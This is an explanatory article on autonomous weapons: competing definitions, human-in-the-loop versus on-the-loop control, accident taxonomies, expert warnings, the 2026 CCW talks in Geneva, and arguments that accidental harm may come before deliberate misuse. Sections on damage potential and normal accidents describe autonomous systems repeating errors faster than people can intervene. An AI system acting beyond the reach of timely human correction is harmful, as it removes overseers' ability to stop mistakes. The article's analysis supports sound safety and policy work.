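# Autonomous weapons and accidental harm: expert warnings, accidents on record and safety engineering

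## What autonomous weapons are and what counts as an accident

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. People still decide whether to switch it on, where to put it and what kind of target it should attack, but nobody approves each attack. Some of these weapons are decades old, such as the automatic guns that warships carry against incoming missiles. Others are recent and fairly cheap, such as small drones that recognise vehicles with a camera.

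Diplomats have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, those talks had mostly focused on who is responsible for a machine's attack, which leaves out many of the ways these weapons can hurt people by accident. Discussing such accidents requires defining "autonomous weapon" and "accident", and both are harder to define than they seem.

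### Two definitions and a landmine

Most people start from the definition in the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), under which an autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". ("Engage" is the military word for attack.) The 2012 edition of the directive had "human operator" instead of "operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the removal of "human", but also that the new glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change is smaller than it looks.

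The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, considers a weapon autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. It calls these two steps the weapon's "critical functions". The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat the American and ICRC definitions as one "standard view", which seems right on the wording alone. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence, and a purely mechanical device can qualify.

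The ICRC and US Department of Defense definitions differ in scope, most clearly over landmines. An anti-vehicle mine can explode weeks after someone arms it, when its sensor registers a lorry that no person chose as a target. By the ICRC's test this is an autonomous weapon, if a primitive one, and Lundgren and Wood, citing the ICRC among others, list landmines alongside missile interceptors. A mine would fit the wording of the American definition well enough, but the department's directive excludes mines, along with cyber weapons and unguided munitions. Since mines kill and injure thousands of people a year, the number of victims attributed to autonomous weapons will vary greatly depending on whether mines are included.

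Under the American definition, a guided weapon is semi-autonomous only if a person has selected the individual target or a "specific target group". The glossary defines that phrase narrowly, so a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group but a model of tank does not. A missile that a pilot sends against five tanks on a road is therefore semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself for the last ten kilometres. The same missile is autonomous if the pilot sends it to look for any tank of that model in a valley.

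Other governments have set a much higher threshold for autonomy. The British Ministry of Defence used to reserve the term "autonomous" for machines capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", which let it state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. It has since softened that wording. Lundgren and Wood report that the UN's expert group agreed a definition in 2026, but only for *lethal* systems, those able to attack in a way that causes loss of life. They think this definition is too broad to serve its purpose, because even a weapon that only shoots at missiles can kill people when the debris lands on a town.

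There is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). In June 2026 the White House ordered that the American directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS wants the definition to also cover targeting software, meaning the programs that merge sensor data and choose what to strike, regardless of which drone or missile carries out the strike. Ten years earlier, UNIDIR had raised a similar worry, that a definition limited to what happens after launch would miss failures in the software that recommended the target.

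One objection from Lundgren and Wood, legalistic but fair, concerns accidents. Read strictly, a definition based on what a weapon *can* do excludes a broken weapon, so a regulation using that definition would stop applying when the weapon malfunctioned. They propose adding "if properly functioning", so that a drone with a faulty camera still counts as an autonomous weapon.

### In the loop and on the loop

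With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. For example, the crew of a remotely piloted aircraft may watch a target on video and release every missile themselves. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Phalanx, the US Navy's radar-guided gun for shooting down missiles close to a ship, works this way in its automatic mode. It tracks an incoming missile and fires, and a sailor at a console can order it to hold.

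How useful that sailor's veto is depends on time. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a kilometre in about three seconds, and the gun reaches only a few kilometres. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry on these weapons, therefore puts Phalanx in a third class, *out* of the loop, together with Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence. A person can intervene in both, but the human ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". The entry also uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons with a human on the loop, whereas the Department of Defense counts an operator-supervised weapon as fully autonomous. The same gun can thus carry three different labels, and the label is a poor guide to what the operator could have prevented, which is better judged by how many seconds were available and what the screen showed during them.

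American policy does not require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase had never appeared in the Defense Department's policy and that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons. The revised text calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can exercise judgment by deciding when and where to switch a weapon on.

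### The main kinds of weapon

Air defence has the longest history. Systems such as Phalanx and the American Patriot missile, which shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003, have automatic modes because attacks can come too fast, or too many at once, for people to handle one by one. The Department of Defense treats this as a familiar use. It requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, but exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against such attacks, provided they target equipment and not people. The 2023 revision of the policy extended the exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles, and an analyst told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot. Limiting targets to equipment protects people less than it seems to, because an aircraft counts as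 equipment even when it has a crew inside.

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that searches an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. Both sides in the war in Ukraine use them. Some designs wait for an operator to confirm the target, and others can attack without confirmation. It is often impossible to tell from the wreckage whether an operator confirmed the target.

Other drones drop or fire weapons and fly home. Some carry an explosive charge, and a pilot steers them into the target over a video link. Jamming tends to cut that link in the last few hundred metres, so manufacturers add software that keeps tracking the target once the pilot has marked it. Under the American definition, a drone with this software is still semi-autonomous because a person selected the target.

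Uncrewed boats range from small craft packed with explosives to ships such as the US Navy's experimental Sea Hunter. Even without firing anything, a heavy, fast-moving boat can hurt people by colliding with other boats. The American directive does not cover unarmed boats.

### Four things that people run together

When an autonomous weapon hurts the wrong person, news reports tend to say it "malfunctioned" or "went rogue". Those words cover at least four kinds of event. The examples in the table are invented.

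| Event | Example | Did the weapon work as specified? | Did its users mean to hit that target? | Did they mean to harm those victims? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malfunction | A cracked circuit board makes a sentry gun fire into the camp it guards. | No | No | No |
| Accident without malfunction | A loitering munition, set to attack anything with a tank's heat signature, dives on a combine harvester. | Yes | No | No |
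| Deliberate use with unintended victims | A commander sends an explosive drone against an ammunition lorry, and the blast kills a family asleep in the house behind it. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deliberate misuse | A militia sets its drones to attack everyone who leaves a polling station. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In a malfunction, a part or program fails to do what its specification requires. An accident is unintended harm, whether or not anything malfunctioned. The sentry gun's malfunction is also an accident if it wounds someone, but not if the bullets hit an empty tent. In the harvester case, investigators could examine the munition's software and find no malfunction, because the mistake was in the instruction or in the decision to send the munition over farmland in August.

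The Department of Defense uses "failure" for any loss of intended function, and its list of causes includes human error, jamming, enemy hacking and unanticipated battlefield situations as well as malfunctions. UNIDIR adopted the 2012 version of that definition and reserved "accident" for failures that harm unintended people or cause harm at an unintended time or place. Most of the possible causes on UNIDIR's chart have nothing to do with a broken part. The chart includes coding errors, but also poor training, civilian objects that look like targets, surroundings that change after launch, and automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

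An unintended engagement is an attack on people or objects that the operators or commanders did not mean to attack. The term overlaps with "accident" but does not mean the same thing. A drone that dives at an ambulance and misses has made an unintended engagement, even though it harmed nobody. An uncrewed boat that rams a fishing vessel has caused an accident without attacking anything. The American definition also includes collateral damage, but only damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent permit. Bystanders killed near a target may therefore be included or left out, depending on what the commander knew and had judged acceptable. An official count of unintended engagements will thus omit some deaths that nobody wanted.

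A hazard comes before any of these and is a state of a system that can lead to an accident under some conditions. An air-defence battery in automatic mode with nobody watching the screen is a hazard even when no aircraft are nearby. Engineers care about hazards because they can find and remove them before anyone gets hurt.

### Friendly fire and IFF

Friendly fire, or fratricide, is an attack that hits one's own or allied forces by mistake. The main technical defence against it in the air is identification friend or foe (IFF). A ground station or ship sends a coded radio query, a transponder on the aircraft answers automatically, and a correct coded reply identifies the aircraft as friendly.

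Despite its name, identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment can only identify friends. An aircraft that does not reply may be an enemy, or it may be an ally whose transponder has failed, who has loaded yesterday's code, or whose reply was lost in interference. Someone has to decide in advance what the weapon should do when an aircraft does not reply, and in an automatic mode that decision is already in the software. IFF also cannot identify civilians who have no transponder, such as a farmer on a tractor.

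### Why a reliable weapon can be unsafe

Reliability is the likelihood that a weapon does what its specification requires, and safety is freedom from unacceptable unintended harm. A weapon that never fires is safe but useless. Better parts can make a weapon more reliable without necessarily making it safer. If a loitering munition has misclassified a combine harvester as a target, for example, a better motor only makes it more likely to hit the harvester.

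A weapon can meet its specification and still be unsafe. Suppose an air-defence system classifies 99 per cent of hostile aircraft and 99 per cent of friendly aircraft correctly, as its specification requires, and that one in every thousand aircraft it detects is hostile. Out of 10,000 aircraft, 10 are hostile, and the system identifies nearly all of them. But it also misclassifies 1 per cent of the 9,990 friendly aircraft, or about 100, as hostile. If it fired at everything it classified as hostile, about ten of every eleven attacks would be on friendly aircraft. The same accuracy might be tolerable if most of the aircraft were hostile, so nobody can judge the weapon's safety from its specification without knowing where and when people will use it.

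If the designers required stronger evidence before the system fires, it would attack fewer friendly forces but let through more real missiles, which also kill people, usually those the weapon was there to protect. The Department of Defense acknowledges this trade-off in its definition of failure. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not pursuing the lowest possible risk by "never engaging targets". The directive gives no figure for "acceptable", and the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees how minimum thresholds for risk and reliability are set.

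## Which experts have warned, and what they fear

Experts have warned publicly about autonomous weapons since at least 2007. Some are most afraid of weapons that work exactly as their buyers want, and others of weapons that hit the wrong people by accident. Better testing could prevent many accidents, but it would not stop a government that wants to massacre people, and might even give it a more dependable weapon.

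### Cheap weapons that kill at scale

On 28 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter from AI and robotics researchers. Thousands of researchers signed it, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the institute. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control" and expected such weapons to be feasible within years, not decades.

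Much of the letter is about price. Unlike a nuclear bomb, an armed quadcopter does not need expensive, hard-to-get materials. The signatories therefore expected that once a major military power began to mass-produce autonomous weapons, which they called "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", the weapons would soon reach the black market, and from there terrorists, dictators and warlords.

Russell has since warned mainly about scale. A rifle needs someone to fire it, and a remotely piloted drone needs a pilot. If weapons find their own targets, a few people can launch as many as they can afford, so Russell classes them as potential weapons of mass destruction. In 2017 Russell and the institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones with face recognition hunt down politicians and students. Campaigners showed it to diplomats in Geneva.

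All of this is a forecast, and none of it requires a malfunction. The researchers were right that small drones able to recognise targets would become fairly cheap. The mass attack in the film is much more speculative. Paul Scharre, a former US soldier who has also warned about autonomous weapons, objected at the time that governments had little reason to mass-produce drones for killing civilians, and that defences such as jammers and nets already existed. Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues replied that those defences would not work against large numbers of small drones.

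### Weapons that cannot tell civilians from fighters

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, warned about autonomous weapons in a newspaper article in 2007 and two years later co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The law of war allows attacks on fighters but not on civilians. Sharkey argued that machines could not follow this rule because their sensors were too poor to tell the two apart and programmers had no usable definition of a civilian to give them. The relevant treaty defines civilians only as people who are not combatants. Even with a better definition, he argued, a machine would lack the common sense to see that a soldier is trying to surrender.

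Human Rights Watch campaigned against fully autonomous weapons. Its report *Losing Humanity*, published on 19 November 2012, called for a treaty to ban the weapons before anyone deployed them. Two days later the Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons, which permitted such weapons subject to review.

Sharkey argued from what machines could do at the time, and the point about sensors is weaker now because image recognition is far better than it was in 2007. The rest of the argument has held up better. A man carrying a rifle may be a fighter or a shepherd guarding his flock, and a sharper image does not show which he is. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin took the opposite view, that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than frightened soldiers do.

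In a working paper for the UN talks of August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. A farmhouse is a military objective only while soldiers are using it, so a weapon allowed to attack one would have to detect whether they still are. The restriction would avoid that problem, but it would not protect the driver of a harvester that the software mistakes for a tank.

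The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the United Nations also jointly appealed for binding rules that month. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes their warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". This objection is different because no test result can resolve it. Someone who believes it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person will still believe so if the machine never makes a mistake.

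### Accidents as the main danger

The people who worry most about accidents tend to have defence backgrounds, and few began by asking for a ban. Scharre served in Iraq and Afghanistan as an Army Ranger and later led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive. In a 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre warned that a flawed autonomous weapon could repeat the same mistake many times before anyone stopped it. Scharre mainly advised keeping people involved closely enough to limit the damage.

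UNIDIR's study of accidents appeared the same year, under the institute's name alone. It drew on an April 2016 meeting of experts that included Scharre and John Borrie, a UNIDIR researcher. Borrie had spoken in New York in 2014 about catastrophic accidents in complex systems, the study's main theme.

UNIDIR concluded that pairing a person with the machine would not be enough to prevent unintended harm. Research in aerospace had found that more automation can increase the operator's workload and leave the operator less sure of what the machine is doing. Commanders also have priorities besides safety. A commander planning a surprise attack may order radio silence, even though nobody could then call the weapon back. Commanders also wouldn't want weapons that behave too predictably, because the enemy could learn to counter them.

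Richard Danzig, US Secretary of the Navy from 1998 to 2001, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that militaries racing for an advantage adopt complex technologies, including AI and engineered microbes, before they understand them, and will sometimes lose control of them. Because one country's accident can harm another, he asked rivals to agree on ways to report accidents and on joint plans for dealing with them.

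These warnings rest on more evidence than the others, but most of it comes from outside the field of autonomous weapons. UNIDIR's main examples are the Chernobyl reactor, the two lost space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, all of which failed despite careful design and backup systems. In 2016 the institute thought that militaries had deployed few, if any, weapons that were autonomous in a general sense, so it was reasoning by analogy. Analogy is a sensible starting point for a new technology, but it cannot be used to estimate how often such weapons will fail.

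### AI that is not reliable enough yet

Missy Cummings flew fighter jets for the US Navy and is now an engineering professor at George Mason University. In a 2017 paper for Chatham House, a London think tank, Cummings argued that computers do well at tasks with clear rules and good sensor data, but badly in uncertain situations that require knowledge and experience. Such situations are common in war. Cummings has also argued that the debate over human control neglects certification, which means proving through testing that a weapon does what it should. People also make many targeting mistakes, so keeping a person in control does not make a weapon safe.

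The most prominent recent warning of this type came from Anthropic, a company that sells AI to the military. American defence and intelligence agencies use its AI model, Claude, for tasks such as intelligence analysis and planning. On 26 February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to let the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, and that using them this way would put both soldiers and civilians at risk.

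Amodei does not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. In the statement, he calls the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and says fully autonomous ones may also prove critical. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. According to Amodei, officials insisted that the company allow "any lawful use" and threatened to label it a supply-chain risk or to compel it under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry.

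The Pentagon rejected the company's limits the next day. Human Rights Watch wrote in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that this was a clear sign the Pentagon was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards.

Amodei had been writing about accidents for a decade by then. In the summer of 2016, he and five other AI researchers published a paper describing machine-learning accidents as "unintended and harmful behaviour", and UNIDIR used that description in its study that year.

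Anthropic's 2026 statement is more credible because the company knows its own models better than outsiders do and was putting a government contract at risk. But the statement gives no error rates or test results. It also concerns large general-purpose models like Claude, which most autonomous weapons in service, including the Phalanx gun, do not use. The warning is about models "today", so it would no longer apply if they became reliable enough, though the Red Cross's moral objection still would.

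### What governments have done

Governments have mostly responded with talks. Besides its national directive, the United States takes part in the discussions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant the group was to draft what an agreement might contain without deciding whether it would be binding.

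The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group for 30 days of formal meetings over three years, working from a draft that diplomats called the rolling text. Support for turning it into a treaty grew. In September 2025, Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

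UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In den Bosch told Reuters in March that countries would realistically miss that deadline.

The United States had meanwhile grown more hostile to international rules. In 2024 it voted for a UN resolution on military uses of AI. The following year it voted against a similar resolution, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports the American explanation that the resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

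### The expert group's text

The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. Its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system covers any combination of weapons and "technological components operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly effect without an operator intervening. The word "lethal" was disputed. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported that China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few states that insisted on it in 2025.

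The new definition is based mostly on capability. In a session before its adoption, which the United Nations transcribed automatically, In den Bosch explained that only what a system can do matters, not its design purpose or main function. He also drew much the same line as the American directive does, saying that the definition covers a weapon sent against a whole class of target but not one sent against a particular enemy formation.

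The legal scholar Aurel Sari sees a problem with the phrase "components operating together" in the new wording of the definition. Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated", which limited the definition to parts the weapon needs in order to work. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari points out that a modern military network may take data from one sensor today and another tomorrow. Read literally, the new wording could make any of those sensors part of an autonomous weapon, and countries might then have to review the sensor's legality as they would a new missile's. The broader definition is an advantage for accident prevention, because a fault in a distant sensor can send a weapon to the wrong target, just as a fault in its own camera can.

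The issue most closely tied to the fear of accidents was whether the text should require weapons to be predictable and reliable. In January 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants complained that the latest version lacked language on predictability and reliability that they had already agreed. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, asked in March for the language to be restored, and it was back in the first draft of the final report, sent to delegations on 7 July. In August, the ICRC described one paragraph of that draft as imposing requirements of "predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability". The last two mean that people should be able to trace what a weapon did and explain why.

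On 3 September In den Bosch presented a revised draft. He acknowledged that some delegations objected to terms in this paragraph because the law of war does not use them and countries disagree on their meaning, so he had added explanations. The transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), also records Switzerland's warning that any further deletion or dilution could put the whole package at risk. Brazil said wholesale deletions would be "untenable".

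The deletions came the next day. Tan Jingjing (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a dispatch for China's state news agency Xinhua, relays a *Washington Post* investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. According to the investigation, American and Russian diplomats got the requirement for predictable and reliable operation removed in a meeting closed to campaigners, with the UN's cameras off. They also removed provisions on ethics and on having a person review AI-identified targets before a strike. Each country had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

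Xinhua is not a neutral source on American diplomacy, but other accounts are consistent with this one. Austria told a meeting the following week that "a few delegations" had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted. The *Post* also noted that several of the deleted provisions resembled requirements in the Pentagon's own 2023 directive. The White House ordered a revision of that directive in June, but the Pentagon had not published it by late September.

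In den Bosch, presenting the adopted report in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, described measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances "can be understood". In an earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), countries would reach that understanding by testing and evaluating a weapon to learn its capabilities and limitations, and by reviewing its legality again after any change with a "significant impact" on how it selects and attacks targets.

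Stop Killer Robots objected to that draft. It cautioned against relying on "realistic simulations" for testing and wanted the word "significant" removed, because a government could decide that a software update was too minor to need a review. The chair's September draft used the word "material" for such changes, a term In den Bosch considered clearer than words such as "substantially".

Requiring people to understand a weapon is weaker than requiring the weapon to be reliable. An army could test a drone thoroughly and understand it very well, yet still have a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle one time in twenty. Other rules would still apply. The July draft, for example, prohibited using these weapons where nobody could anticipate and limit their effects as the law of war requires. But a rule of that kind leaves each government to judge its own weapons, and the text sets no minimum level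 of reliability.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, although it did not reflect all the progress countries had made.

### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a protocol, as a treaty under the CCW is called. Their proposal named no specific prohibitions and would build on the experts' text (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons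 treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, cites as evidence of broad support for international controls.

A clear majority backed negotiations early in the week. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the conference required consensus, and Russia had already disrupted it on Monday by blocking its agenda.

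Most of the retreat from a treaty happened on the last night. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how supporters kept weakening the proposal to win over the two countries. A "framework protocol" became a protocol, and then an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft on the screen still included the wording "negotiate" and "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

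The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft one. According to the legal news site Jurist, members will wait until the drafting ends to decide whether it will be binding, and will again decide by consensus. News agencies interpreted the result in opposite ways. Chronicle.lu published Reuters' story as *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), while the Associated Press said in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that efforts to establish rules had "run aground". Both interpretations are defensible, since states will have a text to debate but no obligation to accept it.

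The main opponents gave different reasons. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia maintained that the law of war already covers these weapons, and it had told the preparatory meeting in September that each country should choose its own form of human control. It also believed the weapons could reduce harm in war.

Türkiye had objected in September as well, though it joined the consensus on the experts' report. Its delegation insisted that the text should not become the basis for a binding agreement, restrict legitimate research, or oblige anyone to share source code or training data. The last condition matters for safety because outsiders who cannot examine a weapon's software or training data must rely largely on its owner's account of the tests.

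Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted that the members had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate. Tegmark called it "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years".

Countries that want a treaty can still write one elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 after CCW talks produced only partial restrictions. In den Bosch said in March that some might try this if the Geneva talks failed. Such a treaty would not need the consent of Russia or the United States, but it would bind them only if they joined.

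## Why unintended injury is expected before deliberate harm

Armies are testing and buying autonomous weapons now, whatever the Geneva talks produce. Many people who worry about accidents expect one to cause harm before any dictator or terrorist uses such a weapon for a massacre.

This argument tends to mix two claims. The timing claim is that the first people an autonomous weapon injures will be injured by accident. The frequency claim is that accidents are more likely than deliberate use to cause injury throughout a weapon's service. Either can be true without the other. For example, if a sentry gun wounded a technician during a trial and then shot only its intended targets in a war, the timing claim could be true and the frequency claim false.

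"Deliberate harm" is ambiguous too. An army that uses a drone to kill the crew of an enemy tank harms them deliberately, and usually lawfully. If those deaths count, the claim that accidental harm will be more frequent is hard to defend in a large war, since an army would soon give up a weapon that hit the wrong target more often than the right one. The claim is much more plausible if "deliberate harm" means only deliberate misuse, such as an attack on voters leaving a polling station.

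### Where the idea comes from

The idea began with computers in general. In *Moral Machines* (2009), a book about building computers that can make ethical decisions, the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen predicted that a computer acting without human oversight would cause a catastrophe. In *6 Ways to Build Robots that Will Not Harm Humans* (2008), they had already called such a disaster "just a matter of time", and thought it would probably happen in circumstances the engineers could not have predicted. In Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach named power grids, financial networks and lethal weapons as the computer systems most likely to hurt a number of people, so a blackout would also fulfil the prediction.

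In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) later made a detailed case about weapons. He assumed that they could do their job lawfully most of the time and asked what would happen the rest of the time. One of his analogies was the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes, at least partly because automated trading programs reacted to one another. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody can impose a similar halt in a war.

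The expectation that accidents will come before deliberate harm is an inference from work by Scharre and UNIDIR, and it needs some further steps. Scharre compared weapons that attack by themselves with weapons that wait for approval, rather than accidents with massacres. UNIDIR argued that accidents were inevitable, but this doesn't mean they would come first.

### Why accidents would come first

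A new weapon spends its first years around engineers, test crews, soldiers in training and people who live near the range, so it can injure them before it is ever used against an enemy. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) reports that four crashes killed 30 American service members during development of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Mature equipment is dangerous too. From 2006 to 2020, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members, most of them inside the United States.

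The Osprey is an imperfect comparison because it carried people. Testers can fit a drone with a dummy warhead and fly it over a cleared range, where a crash kills nobody. Early exposure matters much more for weapons that people work beside, such as a gun on a ship's deck.

Testing catches many faults but is bad at catching those that need several things to go wrong together. The American sociologist Charles Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal accidents" because they are a natural product of certain technologies, not because they happen often. He blamed complexity, which lets parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, and tight coupling, which leaves no slack between parts, so that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in.

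The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. As Scharre retells it from Perrow's book, a leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed in their pipework, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. The reactor overheated and shut itself down. A relief valve then opened to release steam and stuck open, and its indicator light failed as well. All of this took 13 seconds, but the operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. The accident killed nobody. Each fault was minor and preventable on its own.

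An autonomous weapon probably has both of Perrow's properties. Its sensors, recognition software, navigation and radio links all feed one another, often within a fraction of a second. Backups are only a partial solution because, as UNIDIR pointed out, each one adds parts that can interact in new ways, and people take more risks when they believe a backup will save them. Programming errors are another source of accidents. Scharre cites an estimate that even rigorously tested code can have 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines. At that rate, a program of 20 million lines, about the size of the F-35 fighter's, would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless.

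Perrow's theory is less useful as a forecast. It holds that accidents are inevitable over a long enough period but gives no rate, so no number of safe years could refute it. Some organisations, such as aircraft-carrier crews, also run hazardous technology for long periods with very few accidents. And even if an accident is certain within 50 years, a deliberate massacre may happen first.

Early accidents are more likely because conditions on the battlefield differ from those on the test range. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed that the crossing would cause this failure. Image recognition can fail in stranger ways. Scharre describes an experiment in which neural networks, programs that learn from examples, identified patterns resembling television static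 as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence.

An enemy has good reason to search for weaknesses like these. If hackers turn a drone against its owners, the hackers intended the attack even though the owners did not. Counting such attacks as accidents makes the argument that accidents will come before deliberate harm look stronger than it is.

Once something does go wrong, an autonomous weapon has nobody in place to stop it. A person who approves each attack may well let the first mistake through, but can usually prevent the second. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a weapon could do before anyone corrects it. It depends on the warhead, the amount of ammunition, the weapon's speed and range, and the time until a person can intervene. He compares four weapons that hunt for radars, two real and two hypothetical, and supposes that all four have the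 same faulty recognition software:

- HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen. It has little time to find a wrong target, and the operator can decline to fire another.
- Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It is more likely to find a wrong target, but it can hit only one.
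- A reusable drone that asks permission might fire one missile at the wrong radar. Its operator could then refuse the next request.
- A reusable drone that does not ask permission could continue until it ran out of missiles.

A reusable drone that can fire without permission is also dangerous before a war starts. A commander who launches a Harpy has already decided to destroy something, but one who sends an armed drone on patrol during a crisis may hope it will not have to fire. If the drone then attacked a real enemy radar, it might start a war that nobody had ordered, even though its software had picked a valid target.

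Rivalry between countries could shorten the testing that would catch some of these problems. Scharre (2018) quotes Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, warning in 2016 that others were "not going to be as constrained as we are". In a 2021 article, Scharre nevertheless rejects the idea of an AI arms race. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Scharre worries that officials who believe they are in a race will field weapons too early.

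The Osprey's managers planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors but carried out only 33, and in April 2000 that airflow caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, so this is evidence about the danger of haste in general, not of haste caused by competition with foreign rivals.

Rushed deployment also does not clearly support the claim that unintended injury will come before deliberate harm. An army that sends a drone to the front after a week of trials exposes its own soldiers to more faults, but it also brings the enemy within range much sooner, so the drone's first victim may well be an intended target.

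### A thousand copies of one flaw

Soldiers also make mistakes, but Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of them across a battlefield would make precisely the same mistake in the same way. Drones of the same model run the same software, so a situation that causes one to make an error will probably cause the same error in the others.

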